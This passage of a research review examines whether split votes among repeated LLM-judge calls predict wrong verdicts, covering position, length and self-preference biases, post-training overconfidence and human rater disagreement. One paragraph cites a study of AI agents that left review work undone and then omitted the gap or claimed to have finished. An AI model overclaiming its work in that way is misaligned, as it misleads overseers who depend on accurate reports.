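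If the judge did reason first, both results could be genuine. Suppose a judge is always wrong on 14% of items and has an 85% chance of being right on each call for the others. A single call is right 73% of the time and the majority of five is right 84% of the time, much as in the MT-Bench test. Voting corrects most of the errors that a narrow margin could have flagged, so most of the remaining wrong verdicts are unanimous. More than half of the right verdicts are split, so the margin's AUROC is only 0.32.

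### What token probabilities imply

The same study contains a more useful estimate of how well the margin can work. When a judge answers without reasoning, the probability it gives to its leading verdict is the vote share that this verdict would get from unlimited calls at temperature 1. Badshah and colleagues measured how well that probability ranks right and wrong verdicts, so their results are also an estimate of the AUROC for an unlimited number of votes:

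| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

These values are well above chance and similar to or somewhat better than the 0.61 to 0.68 calculated from Ding's question-answering data. They suggest that a judge's uncertainty helps predict its errors when the label is a human preference.

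On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the margin's AUROC was only 0.56 and 0.58 for the two smaller Qwen judges, partly because they were right only about 60% of the time. The ceiling given earlier for two-option verdicts is about 0.67 for a judge with that accuracy, even if all its errors are 50/50 guesses. So the margin is likely to be least useful on the items a judge finds hardest, where a warning would be most valuable.

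Counting actual votes would predict errors less well than these figures suggest, because the votes would rarely split. The 7B judge's probabilities on MT-Bench had a calibration error of 0.24. If the judge was overconfident at every confidence level, which seems likely, the average probability of its leading verdict was about 0.97. At least 85% of five-vote counts at temperature 1 would then be unanimous, and the margin couldn't be used to rank those items against each other.

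Badshah and colleagues also tried changing the prompt between votes. Each of five calls included a different set of worked examples, to imitate five people with different judging habits. Agreement among the calls had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.69, which was above chance but below that of the token probability in all six comparisons. Because the prompts differed, this tests more than random sampling, but it does suggest that five votes from a small judge can contain some information about its errors.

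### Spread of repeated scores

Lail and Markham tested a judge on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. The judge scored every answer eight times on a scale of 1 to 10, without reasoning first. Accuracy tended to be slightly lower when the scores were more spread out (correlation −0.13).

They then tried to use the spread by relying more on an expensive judge when the cheap judge's scores varied. This blend was right 83.2% of the time on the questions used to tune it, but only 80.2% on questions held back from the tuning. That was slightly below the 81.5% they got by averaging eight scores from the expensive judge alone. They don't recommend any of the three versions they tried.

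This result is only limited evidence about the vote margin, because the spread of each answer's scores doesn't measure how far apart the two answers' scores are. A margin based on how often one answer's score beats the other's might predict errors better, but Lail and Markham didn't test it.

### Judges whose votes almost never split

Some judges repeat their verdicts so consistently that the margin can flag few of them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 read reports by AI agents that had left part of a review undone and classified each by whether the agent admitted the gap, failed to mention it or claimed to have finished. To check how reliable a single verdict was, the researchers repeated the judging eight times on the same input. All eight verdicts matched for 705 of the 774 reports (91.1%), and the average vote share was 0.977.

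The test has no reference labels for these verdicts, so it measures only repeatability, but it does limit how many errors the margin could have flagged. Even if half of the 69 split verdicts were wrong, they would account for an error rate of only 4.5% over all the reports. Any further errors would be in unanimous verdicts, which the margin would not flag. Most of the splits (43 of 69) were over whether the agent had claimed complete coverage or merely not mentioned the gap, which is a fine distinction for a human reader too.

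*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared judges' repeated scores with human ratings. A small GPT-2 model answered 100 questions three times each, and nine people rated the 300 answers from 0 to 100. Two locally run judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored every answer three times with the same instructions.

| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with human average | Average error, in points |
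|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 |

LLaMA's three scores differed on only 8 of the 300 answers, and Qwen's on 23. Their average errors were 28 and 19 points, so nearly all the serious mistakes must have been on answers that got the same score every time. On the 8 answers where LLaMA's scores varied, the standard deviation averaged about 10 points. Such a large spread might well be a sign of error, but Tiwari didn't compare spread with error answer by answer, and 8 cases would be too few to tell.

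The nine human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other, which is unusually high for ratings of open-ended answers. Disagreement among the raters therefore doesn't explain the judges' errors. Tiwari doesn't state the judges' temperature. At a low temperature, identical scores would be expected, so they would be weak evidence of how certain the judges were.

### Steady judges and steady items

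The evidence that consistency goes with accuracy looks much stronger when researchers compare whole judges. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges three times each with unchanged settings. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when all the runs match. These are the results for checking summaries (SummaC) and comparing chatbots (MT-Bench):

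| Judge | Repeatability, SummaC | Accuracy, SummaC | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Accuracy, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59% | 0.27 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 70% | 0.51 | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79% | 0.56 | 72% |

In every case, the more repeatable judge was also more accurate. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in eight judges from two model families. Judges that changed their verdicts more often after an order swap were less accurate on LLMBar, with a correlation of −0.957.

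*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* has the broadest comparison, covering 13 judges. It uses two measures of inconsistency. One is the share of answer pairs whose verdict changes when the order of the answers is swapped. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to remove contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Neither measure comes from repeating an identical call. Across the judges, the two measures had rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.79 with the error rate on the hardest part of LLMBar, and 0.89 and 0.88 with the error rate on questions from RewardBench 2.

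The link between contradictions and errors is partly logical. If the correct verdicts form a consistent ranking, any set of contradictory verdicts must contain at least one error, so a judge with many contradictions can't have a low error rate.

None of these correlations shows that the margin identifies a single judge's wrong verdicts. Suppose one judge splits its votes on 10% of items and is wrong on 10%, while another splits on 30% and is wrong on 30%. The less consistent judge is wrong more often. But if each judge is wrong equally often on unanimous and split items, the margin has an AUROC of 0.5 for both. Someone choosing between the judges should pick the more consistent one, but the margins wouldn't help them decide which of its verdicts to check.

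Even between judges, the pattern has exceptions. In Tiwari's test, LLaMA was the more consistent of the two and the less accurate.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compares 13 judges' consistency on easy and hard pairs of answers. The answers in the easy set came from six models of very different ability, while those in the hard set came from a single model and were much closer in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict changed when the answers were swapped on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones, and the other 12 judges were also less consistent on the hard pairs. Verdicts were therefore less stable when the answers were close, as one would expect if narrow margins mark difficult items. But the comparison doesn't show that the unstable verdicts were wrong more often than the stable ones.

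Haldar and Hockenmaier's data could help show whether split verdicts are wrong more often than unanimous ones. Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of the 761 MT-Bench comparisons, which leaves nearly 300 with a split vote. Every comparison has at least two human ratings to check the verdicts against. This check would need no new calls to the judge, but the published results give only the averages.

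## Which wrong verdicts does a judge give unanimously, and why?

If a judge gives the same wrong verdict on every call, its votes never split, so the margin doesn't reveal the error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make such errors when answering questions in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For each question, they took the model's most probable answer and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise.

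In tests of nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent (unanimous) errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Unanimous errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Tan and colleagues then tried to detect wrong answers using semantic entropy, the entropy of the replies after grouping those with the same meaning. Across four models and both question sets, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

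Part of this contrast comes from how Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors. They chose errors where the replies didn't differ, so the entropy was bound to be close to zero. Right answers can have equally low entropy but not lower, which should keep AUROC at or below 0.5. The two results slightly above 0.5 probably come from small differences in sampling or grouping. An AUROC of 0.45 means that about 90% of the right answers were unanimous too.

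In practice, a model makes both kinds of error. If half of Qwen2.5 7B's trivia errors were self-consistent, the AUROC over all its errors would be about 0.68, midway between the AUROCs of 0.45 and 0.91 for each kind alone.

The low temperature also made unanimous errors more common. If a model choosing between two one-word answers gives the wrong one 90% of the time at temperature 1, fifteen samples would all be wrong 21% of the time at that temperature and 83% of the time at temperature 0.5.

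### Most errors can be consistent even when inconsistency is a good warning

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) counted consistent errors on a larger scale. Despite its title, the study tested models answering finance questions, not judges voting repeatedly on one prompt. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 800 questions in their original form and with up to ten kinds of alteration, such as paraphrasing, translation or shuffled options, with three versions of each kind. A consistency score from 0 to 1 measured how well the answers to the original question and its three altered versions agreed.

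| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers had about eight times the odds of being wrong, but 60% of the errors were in the consistent group because it contained 90% of the answers. The 0.8 consistency threshold predicts errors with an AUROC of about 0.66. Accepting only the consistent answers would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. A stricter threshold would have caught few additional errors, since wrong answers with perfect consistency still made up 5.05% of all answers, compared with 5.24% at the 0.8 threshold.

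The same arithmetic applies to a judge that is unanimous on nearly every item. Errors that persist when a question is reworded probably also persist across repeated samples, because rewording should change an answer more than sampling again from the same prompt.

The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to judges. A judge usually has only two or three possible verdicts, so its wrong votes have fewer ways to differ. Each finance question also appears in the table about 29 times on average, so a few questions that models repeatedly get wrong can account for many of the errors. The share of errors that were consistent varied a lot between question sets. It was 48% on the multiple-choice first-level exam for financial analysts and 83% on questions that required a calculated number, although a calculation can go wrong in many more ways. Mistakes in the reference answers could explain some of the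 consistent errors, since a model that is right every time looks consistently wrong if the reference is mistaken.

Some unanimous errors depend on the wording of the prompt, but many don't. Participants in Ding's audit wrote their own prompts, yet for 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong with every participant who tried the question. Confidently wrong here means a vote share of at least 0.8 with no more than 30% of the samples right. Only two or three participants tried each question on average, so "every" is a weaker condition than it sounds.

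### A preference for one position

When a judge compares two answers in the same order on every call, a preference for one position pushes all the votes the same way. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described this bias in early judges, most of which favoured the first answer.

More recent judges can also have strong position biases. *BayesJudge* (2026) showed three judges pairs of summaries in both orders and counted the cases where the order affected the verdict. In 908 such cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second 794 times and whichever came first once. GPT-4o-mini chose the second in both orders 273 times and the first 27 times. DeepSeek V4 Flash was more balanced, with 68 for the second and 38 for the first.

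If one of two summaries is better, a judge that picks the same position in both orders must be wrong in one of them. Someone who runs only one order gets a right or wrong verdict depending on where the better summary was placed.

The size and even the direction of position bias can change with the task. Norman and colleagues found that one position won only about 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's MT-Bench comparisons. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the first answer, with a majority for it on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge*, the same model leaned towards the second answer. A correction measured on one task may therefore make verdicts worse on another.

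A judge can also seem balanced between positions overall when its individual verdicts are unstable, because favouring the first position on some items and the second on others cancels out in the average. Norman and colleagues therefore also measured how often swapping the answers changed the verdict. The median across 16 judges was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. The rate is far higher for some small models. In a check on 1,120 answer pairs in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Llama 3 8B failed to switch its choice to the other position after a swap 76% of the time.

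Position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). A narrow margin would be most useful on these items, but if the answers are always shown in the same order, the judge may vote 10–0 for whichever answer is in the position it is biased toward.

Scoring answers one at a time doesn't fully avoid the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats a scoring rubric as a list of options and finds that judges tend to favour certain positions in the list. It covered six judges and four datasets. Its remedy is to ask the judge several times, reordering the scores so that each appears equally often in each position.

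### Turning a hidden bias into a split vote

Suppose answer A is better than answer B, and a judge always votes for the answer it sees first. Ten calls with A first give a vote of 10–0 for A, which is correct. Ten calls with B first give 0–10, a unanimous error. Neither count alone reveals the bias, but adding them gives 10–10, a margin of zero.

Here is how pooling the two orders affects other kinds of judge. The votes are invented and listed as A–B.

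| What decides the vote | A shown first | B shown first | Pooled | Pooled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 10–0 | 0–10 | 10–10 | 0 |
| Mostly position, partly quality | 10–0 | 3–7 | 13–7 | 0.3 |
| Chance | 5–5 | 5–5 | 10–10 | 0 |
| Quality | 10–0 | 10–0 | 20–0 | 1 |
| A preference for B's greater length | 0–10 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 1 |

For a position-only judge, pooling the votes from both orders replaces a confident verdict, which would be right or wrong depending on the order, with a visible lack of one, but it doesn't show which answer is better. The pooled count alone can't distinguish position bias from chance, so it helps to keep the count for each order. Repeating the calls might settle a split caused by chance, but not one caused by position.

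Judging in both orders needs no extra calls, since ten calls can be split into five in each order. Choosing the order at random for each call works less well because the orders may not split evenly. A judge that picks by position alone always has a margin of zero with five calls in each order, but with ten random orders its margin would average about 0.25, the same as a judge that tosses a coin.

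Many evaluations call the judge only once in each order and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. This catches position bias but discards how strong each preference was. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up the judge's probabilities for each outcome over both orders. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when B comes first, with the rest going to B. The two verdicts disagree, but A's total is 1.3 and B's is 0.7, so A wins. Pooling repeated votes does the same thing for judges whose probabilities aren't available.

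Pooling votes from both answer orders can't reveal a bias that doesn't depend on position, such as the preference for length in the table's last row. The judge in Dooskin's A/B tests voted in both orders and still made unanimous errors, so position alone can't explain those errors.

### Length and style

If a judge favours an answer because it is long, all the judge's votes can be wrong, since the answer's length is the same on every call and whichever answer is shown first.

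*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested whether LLM judges preferred versions of 23 answers that had been padded with repetitive lists. All the judges were vulnerable to some extent, but GPT-4 was much less so than the others.

Norman and colleagues found almost no bias toward longer answers in 21 newer judges. On MT-Bench, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's preference for it was never above 0.011. This is good evidence against a strong, general preference for length under their prompt. It doesn't rule out errors on particular items, and they warn that another rubric might give a different result. The measure also doesn't separate length from quality. If the longer answers in a set tend to be slightly worse, the judge's preference for quality could hide a preference for length.

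A confident tone can have the same effect as length. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites research showing that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that judges also give lower scores to text in languages with little training data.

A researcher can test for these preferences by changing only the suspected feature, for example by having the judge compare an answer with a padded copy that adds no information. A unanimous vote for the padded copy would directly show a bias toward length, while repeating the original comparison would only produce the same votes.

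### The judge's own answers

The 2023 MT-Bench study also raised the possibility that judges favour answers they wrote themselves, but it had too little data to test this. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, called BFF-Bench, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

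Five of those models then acted as judges. They reasoned before each verdict, and Krumdick and colleagues took the majority of five calls at temperature 0.7. Voting evidently didn't remove the judges' bias toward their own answers. On average, they accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves, and the gap was especially large when they had no reference answer or only one they had generated.

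Familiarity may be one cause. *Fairness or Fluency?* describes earlier work suggesting that judges prefer text with low perplexity, which is text the model can easily predict. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity. A text's perplexity is the same on every call, so this preference would tend to produce consistent votes.

A simpler explanation is that the judge repeats its original mistake. If a model miscalculates a figure when answering a question, it may make the same error when checking the answer and conclude that the figure is right. This would look like favouritism even if the judge had no preference for its own writing.

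In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce something to a specification and then check their own work. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then tried to answer it. The models whose checking agreed more often with what they had produced also tended to repeat more medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after adjusting for the models' benchmark scores. Mancoridis and Hitzig didn't measure repeated votes, and ten models are a small sample, but their result is a reason not to treat a model's agreement with itself as a sign of reliability.

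### Problems the judge can't solve

Krumdick and colleagues' main finding concerns questions that the judge itself had answered incorrectly. In one BFF-Bench question, a business leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year of the lease. The total is $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months of 2023 is $7,875. A judge that confuses the expense with the cash paid in 2023 would calculate $3,000. If it made that mistake on every call, its verdicts would unanimously favor an answer of $3,000 over the correct one, whichever was shown first.

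The table gives the judges' agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa. Every comparison was between one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Judge | Judge had answered correctly, no reference | Judge had answered incorrectly, no reference | Judge had answered incorrectly, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
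| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Every judge did much worse on questions it had answered incorrectly. Those questions may also be harder to judge for other reasons, but the last column suggests missing knowledge was the main problem. The same judges agreed far more with the experts on the same questions when they were given a correct reference answer.

These are majority verdicts, so they don't distinguish guessing, which would tend to split a judge's votes, from making the same mistake every time. Krumdick and colleagues counted a tie whenever the verdict changed when the answers were swapped, so some of the low agreement comes from ties rather than wrong choices.

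Giving the judge its own answer as a reference may make it repeat the same mistake where it would otherwise have guessed. On comparisons for questions it had answered incorrectly, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.30 with no reference and 0.16 with its own answer. The uncertainty on each figure is almost 0.1, so the drop isn't conclusive, but the wrong answer showed no sign of helping.

Other wrong references can do more damage. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with a human one and 0.21 with one that people had edited to be wrong. A mistaken reference appears in the prompt on every call, so extra votes are unlikely to correct the resulting error. Such mistakes occur in real benchmarks. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or unsound reasoning in 15 of the GPT-4 references for those 40 MT-Bench questions.

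### Does post-training make judges too consistent?

Position, style and missing knowledge can explain why a judge prefers the wrong answer, but not fully why it does so on every call. One hypothesis is that training makes a judge's answers more consistent than accurate.

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. It can involve training on example answers, on comparisons between better and worse answers, or with rewards for good answers. Ding suggests that post-training may concentrate probability on one answer faster than it makes that answer more likely to be right. This would fit GPT-4.1's high agreement and mediocre accuracy on GPQA, but all the models Ding compared had been through post-training, so the audit can't identify the cause.

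Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a theoretical explanation of why a base model's vote share should match its accuracy. Suppose the model gives its leading answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability would improve the model's predictions, so training should tend to close the gap. Training can do this only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer.

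Training by reward has no such correction. Suppose A is the right verdict on 60% of a certain kind of item, and the judge can't tell which ones. If it votes for A on 60% of calls, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but if it always votes for A, it is right 60% of the time. A reward for each correct verdict therefore favours always voting for A, and the votes then no longer show that A has a 40% chance of being wrong.

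Nakkiran and colleagues tested their prediction in more than 650 experiments, drawing 50 replies per question at temperature 1 and grouping them by meaning. Even the smallest base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered without reasoning. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, while a version also trained on comparisons between answers was much worse calibrated. This comparison is the most useful because all three versions share the same base model.

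*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found a similar change using the models' own probabilities instead of votes. Base models made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors on 22,267 factual questions. Post-training raised the calibration error from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral Nemo 12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama 3.1 8B. The post-trained models often gave invented answers a probability of at least 0.95.

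*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) varied the mixture of texts used in training and found that the type of post-training also mattered. With a balanced mixture, the models' confidence in their answers fell below 0.25 after supervised fine-tuning alone, but stayed above 0.85 when they were then trained on comparisons and finally on rewards. The questions were about values, so the result shows that some methods produce confident answers from balanced data, but it doesn't show that the answers were wrong.

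Post-training doesn't always make a model overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on GSM8K. When a model reasons first, its most common answer to such problems can be right nearly every time, even though many individual replies differ from it. On harder maths problems, the same kind of model was overconfident.

Post-training can also make answers more consistent by making them better. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), training on debates raised the share of unanimous results from 13.4% to 43.4%, and accuracy also improved. Part of the gain in agreement came from better formatting, since the share of replies without a readable answer fell from 13.8% to 0.6%.

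All of this evidence comes from models answering questions, not judging answers. If post-training only sharpens a judge's verdict probabilities, as a lower temperature does, more votes or a higher temperature could bring back some of the splits. But if it makes the judge equally certain of its right and wrong verdicts, more votes won't separate the two. Running the base and post-trained versions of one model as judges on the same labelled pairs would help show which happens.

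## What does a split vote mean when people disagree too?

A judge's votes can split because the judge lacks the information to tell which answer is better, or because people disagree about which is better. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. More information would reduce only the epistemic kind.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of real disagreement. Someone asks a chatbot whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer goes through the considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Raters disagreed about which was better because they wanted different amounts of detail.

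Suppose half of all people would prefer the longer of two answers, and a judge splits 5–5 over ten calls. The vote matches human opinion exactly, but scoring it as right or wrong tells us very little. An eleventh call would break the tie, and a reference label from five raters would depend on which five the researchers happened to ask. Any judge's verdict would match that label half the time.

Labels can also be unreliable when opinion isn't evenly split. If 60% of people prefer the long answer, the majority of five randomly chosen raters will prefer the short one 32% of the time. A judge that always picked the more popular answer would therefore be marked wrong on 32% of such items.

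A judge might also split 5–5 on two answers to a history question because it can't identify which of two dates is right. The vote is the same as for the necklace, but here one verdict is wrong and an expert could correct it, whereas an expert's view on the necklace would be one more opinion.

Disagreements like the one about the necklace are common. Zhang and colleagues studied two sets of chatbot answer pairs, ignoring cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these disagreements, length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors and other faults in the answers, which some raters may have missed, played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. Some human disagreement is therefore epistemic too, and better-informed raters might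 resolve it.

### Separating ignorance from disagreement

In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) tries to measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The judge predicts how a pool of human experts would divide over the possible labels, and the method treats that prediction as a certain number of human labels. For example, a predicted 60–40 split worth five labels counts as three for A and two for B. Adding five real labels, all for B, would change the total to 3–7 and the estimate to 30–70.

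The entropy of this estimate is the total uncertainty, which has two parts:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement in the pool + information expected from one more label

The last term measures ignorance, because one more label adds little information when the pool's opinion is already well known. A 50–50 estimate always has a total of 1 bit. If it rests on the equivalent of two labels, one for each option, 0.28 bits come from ignorance. If it rests on the equivalent of 100 labels, only 0.007 bits do, and the rest is expected disagreement. A 5–5 vote is like a 50–50 estimate with no record of how much evidence it rests on.

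Lail first tested the method on 500 three-sided dice with known biases. Each die represents a pool of experts and each roll represents one expert's label, so a fair die represents an evenly divided pool. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. The method combined this prediction with up to ten actual rolls. Lail measured error by adding up the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares, which gives 0 for a perfect estimate and 2 for a completely wrong one.

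The method separated disagreement from ignorance. Estimated disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.45 with true disagreement and −0.12 with error, while estimated ignorance had a correlation of 0.66 with error and 0.08 with true disagreement. However, Lail also gave the method a measure of how detailed each description was, which hinted at how much information the judge had and may not be available for real items. Total uncertainty correlated with error nearly as strongly as estimated ignorance did (0.57), because the judge predicted an even split whenever it had no relevant information.

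The judge also rated its own confidence from 0 to 100:

| Description of the die | Average error of the judge's prediction | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak (only that the die is weighted) | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 (Lail gives both) | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The judge was most confident when it had no information, and had little confidence in predictions that were almost exact. Across all the dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors (correlation 0.22). This may be because, without a description, the judge was confident that the die was fair.

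Rewording the question wouldn't have revealed the judge's lack of knowledge either. Lail asked it in three ways, and the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities averaged less than 0.002 at every level of description.

The other experiment used ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people labelled whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The judge predicted the split of labels for 3,113 pairs, and Lail kept half of each pair's labels for testing. The predictions had an average error of 0.458, compared with 0.158 between two random halves of the human labels. The judge's stated confidence averaged about 90.

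Lail revealed between 0 and 10 labels per item and compared rules for choosing which tenth of the items to send to experts. The table shows how much error the new labels removed in total:

| Items sent to experts | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Chosen at random | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

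Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty, which was no better than choosing at random. But picking the items with the fewest human labels worked about as well as ranking by ignorance. The method counted the judge's prediction as about five human labels on nearly every item, so its estimate of ignorance depended mostly on how many human labels the item had. The 83% result is also exploratory. Lail's planned main comparison used a related score, which removed 12.7 units of error, and that score's advantage over total uncertainty could have been due to chance.

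The study doesn't test the vote margin, because the judge predicted the split directly instead of casting repeated votes. If a judge's votes did split the way human opinion does, a narrow margin would be much like high total uncertainty. Using it to choose items for experts would then give them many items on which another label changes little.

### Do a judge's votes split where people's do?

A vote share usually can't match both the chance that the verdict is right and the share of people who agree with it. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, and the judge has this information. The votes should be 10–0 for A if the reference label is the majority preference, but 6–4 if they are meant to reflect human opinion.

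*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of whether sampled votes reflect human opinion. Models with 8 to 70 billion parameters labelled each item ten times at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7. On 1,000 answer pairs from HelpSteer2, the variance of the votes correlated with the variance of the human preferences at only 0.00 to 0.13, depending on the model and prompt. On hate speech, the correlation ranged from 0.00 to 0.36.

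Ni and colleagues also selected 200 HelpSteer2 pairs on which at least a third of the raters disagreed with the majority. The models' vote shares differed from the human shares by 0.29 to 0.47 on average. Guessing a 5–5 split for every pair would have been off by at most 0.17, so the models' votes were often much more lopsided than the raters'.

The test was partly biased against the votes, because the prompt called for the label most people would choose. A model that always predicted that label correctly would vote 10–0 even on an item where people split 60–40. Each pair also had only four or five raters, so the share choosing each label was a noisy estimate. Even when trained on HelpSteer2 ratings, small models could barely predict the variance among human raters, with correlations of 0.003 and 0.020.

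In 95% of comparisons, the models' direct estimates of what share of people would choose a label tracked human disagreement better than their repeated votes did. The repeated votes were usually better at predicting the majority label.

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, with 40 model replies per comment. The entropy of a model's labels correlated at 0.20 to 0.24 with the entropy of the human labels. This weak correlation may not come from split votes, because a single reply could name several emotions. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation was nearly the same at temperature 0 (0.216), where repeated replies should hardly differ, as at temperature 1 (0.209).

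These results fit the earlier findings of *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023). On natural language inference questions, models' label distributions matched human distributions poorly, and even more poorly where people disagreed most.

Panels of different models also track human disagreement only loosely. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges each labelled 1,000 ChaosNLI items once, and the entropy of their votes correlated at 0.30 with the entropy of the human labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared the share of votes each label received from a 32-model panel with its share among ChaosNLI's human annotators. The panel matched the human shares about as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the task.

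Yagubyan compares how often a judge's calls matched its own majority (86%) with human agreement rates from earlier studies (66% and 81%). But a judge could have the same overall rate as people while splitting on completely different items.

Models may express doubt more clearly when the answer options include one for uncertainty. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer "hard to say", and they were less certain on questions where the three human annotators agreed less. For an LLM judge, tie votes may therefore be a better sign that people disagree about an item than a split between A and B.

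### Testing the margin on agreed and disputed items

Measured error rates depend on how much people agree. The judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) was more accurate on pairs of arguments where people agreed more strongly (correlation 0.30). The nine-judge panel's majority verdict was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the rest. Some of the panel's errors may be on items where the human label reflects only a narrow preference.

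Pooling items people agree on with items they dispute can make the margin look more useful than it is. Suppose people agree on 60 items and are evenly split on 40. The judge is wrong on 6 of the agreed items and on 20 of the disputed ones, where the labels are effectively random. If its vote margin is narrow on every disputed item and wide on every agreed one, the margin predicts error with an AUROC of 0.75. But within each group the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, and the six real mistakes all have wide margins.

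Mixing agreed and disputed items can also hide how well the vote margin predicts mistakes on the agreed ones. If the margin is narrow on those six mistakes and wide on everything else, the AUROC is 1 for the agreed items but only 0.62 overall.

Researchers testing the margin should therefore use labels with known human agreement, or report results separately for items people agreed on and items they disputed. Dooskin did something similar with the A/B tests by analysing statistically significant results separately. Tiwari's answers would suit a test on agreed items, since the human raters agreed so closely on them.

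Most preference datasets have too few raters to show how much people agree on each item. If people are split 60–40 on an item, three randomly chosen raters will all agree 28% of the time, five will 9% of the time, and ten will less than 1% of the time.

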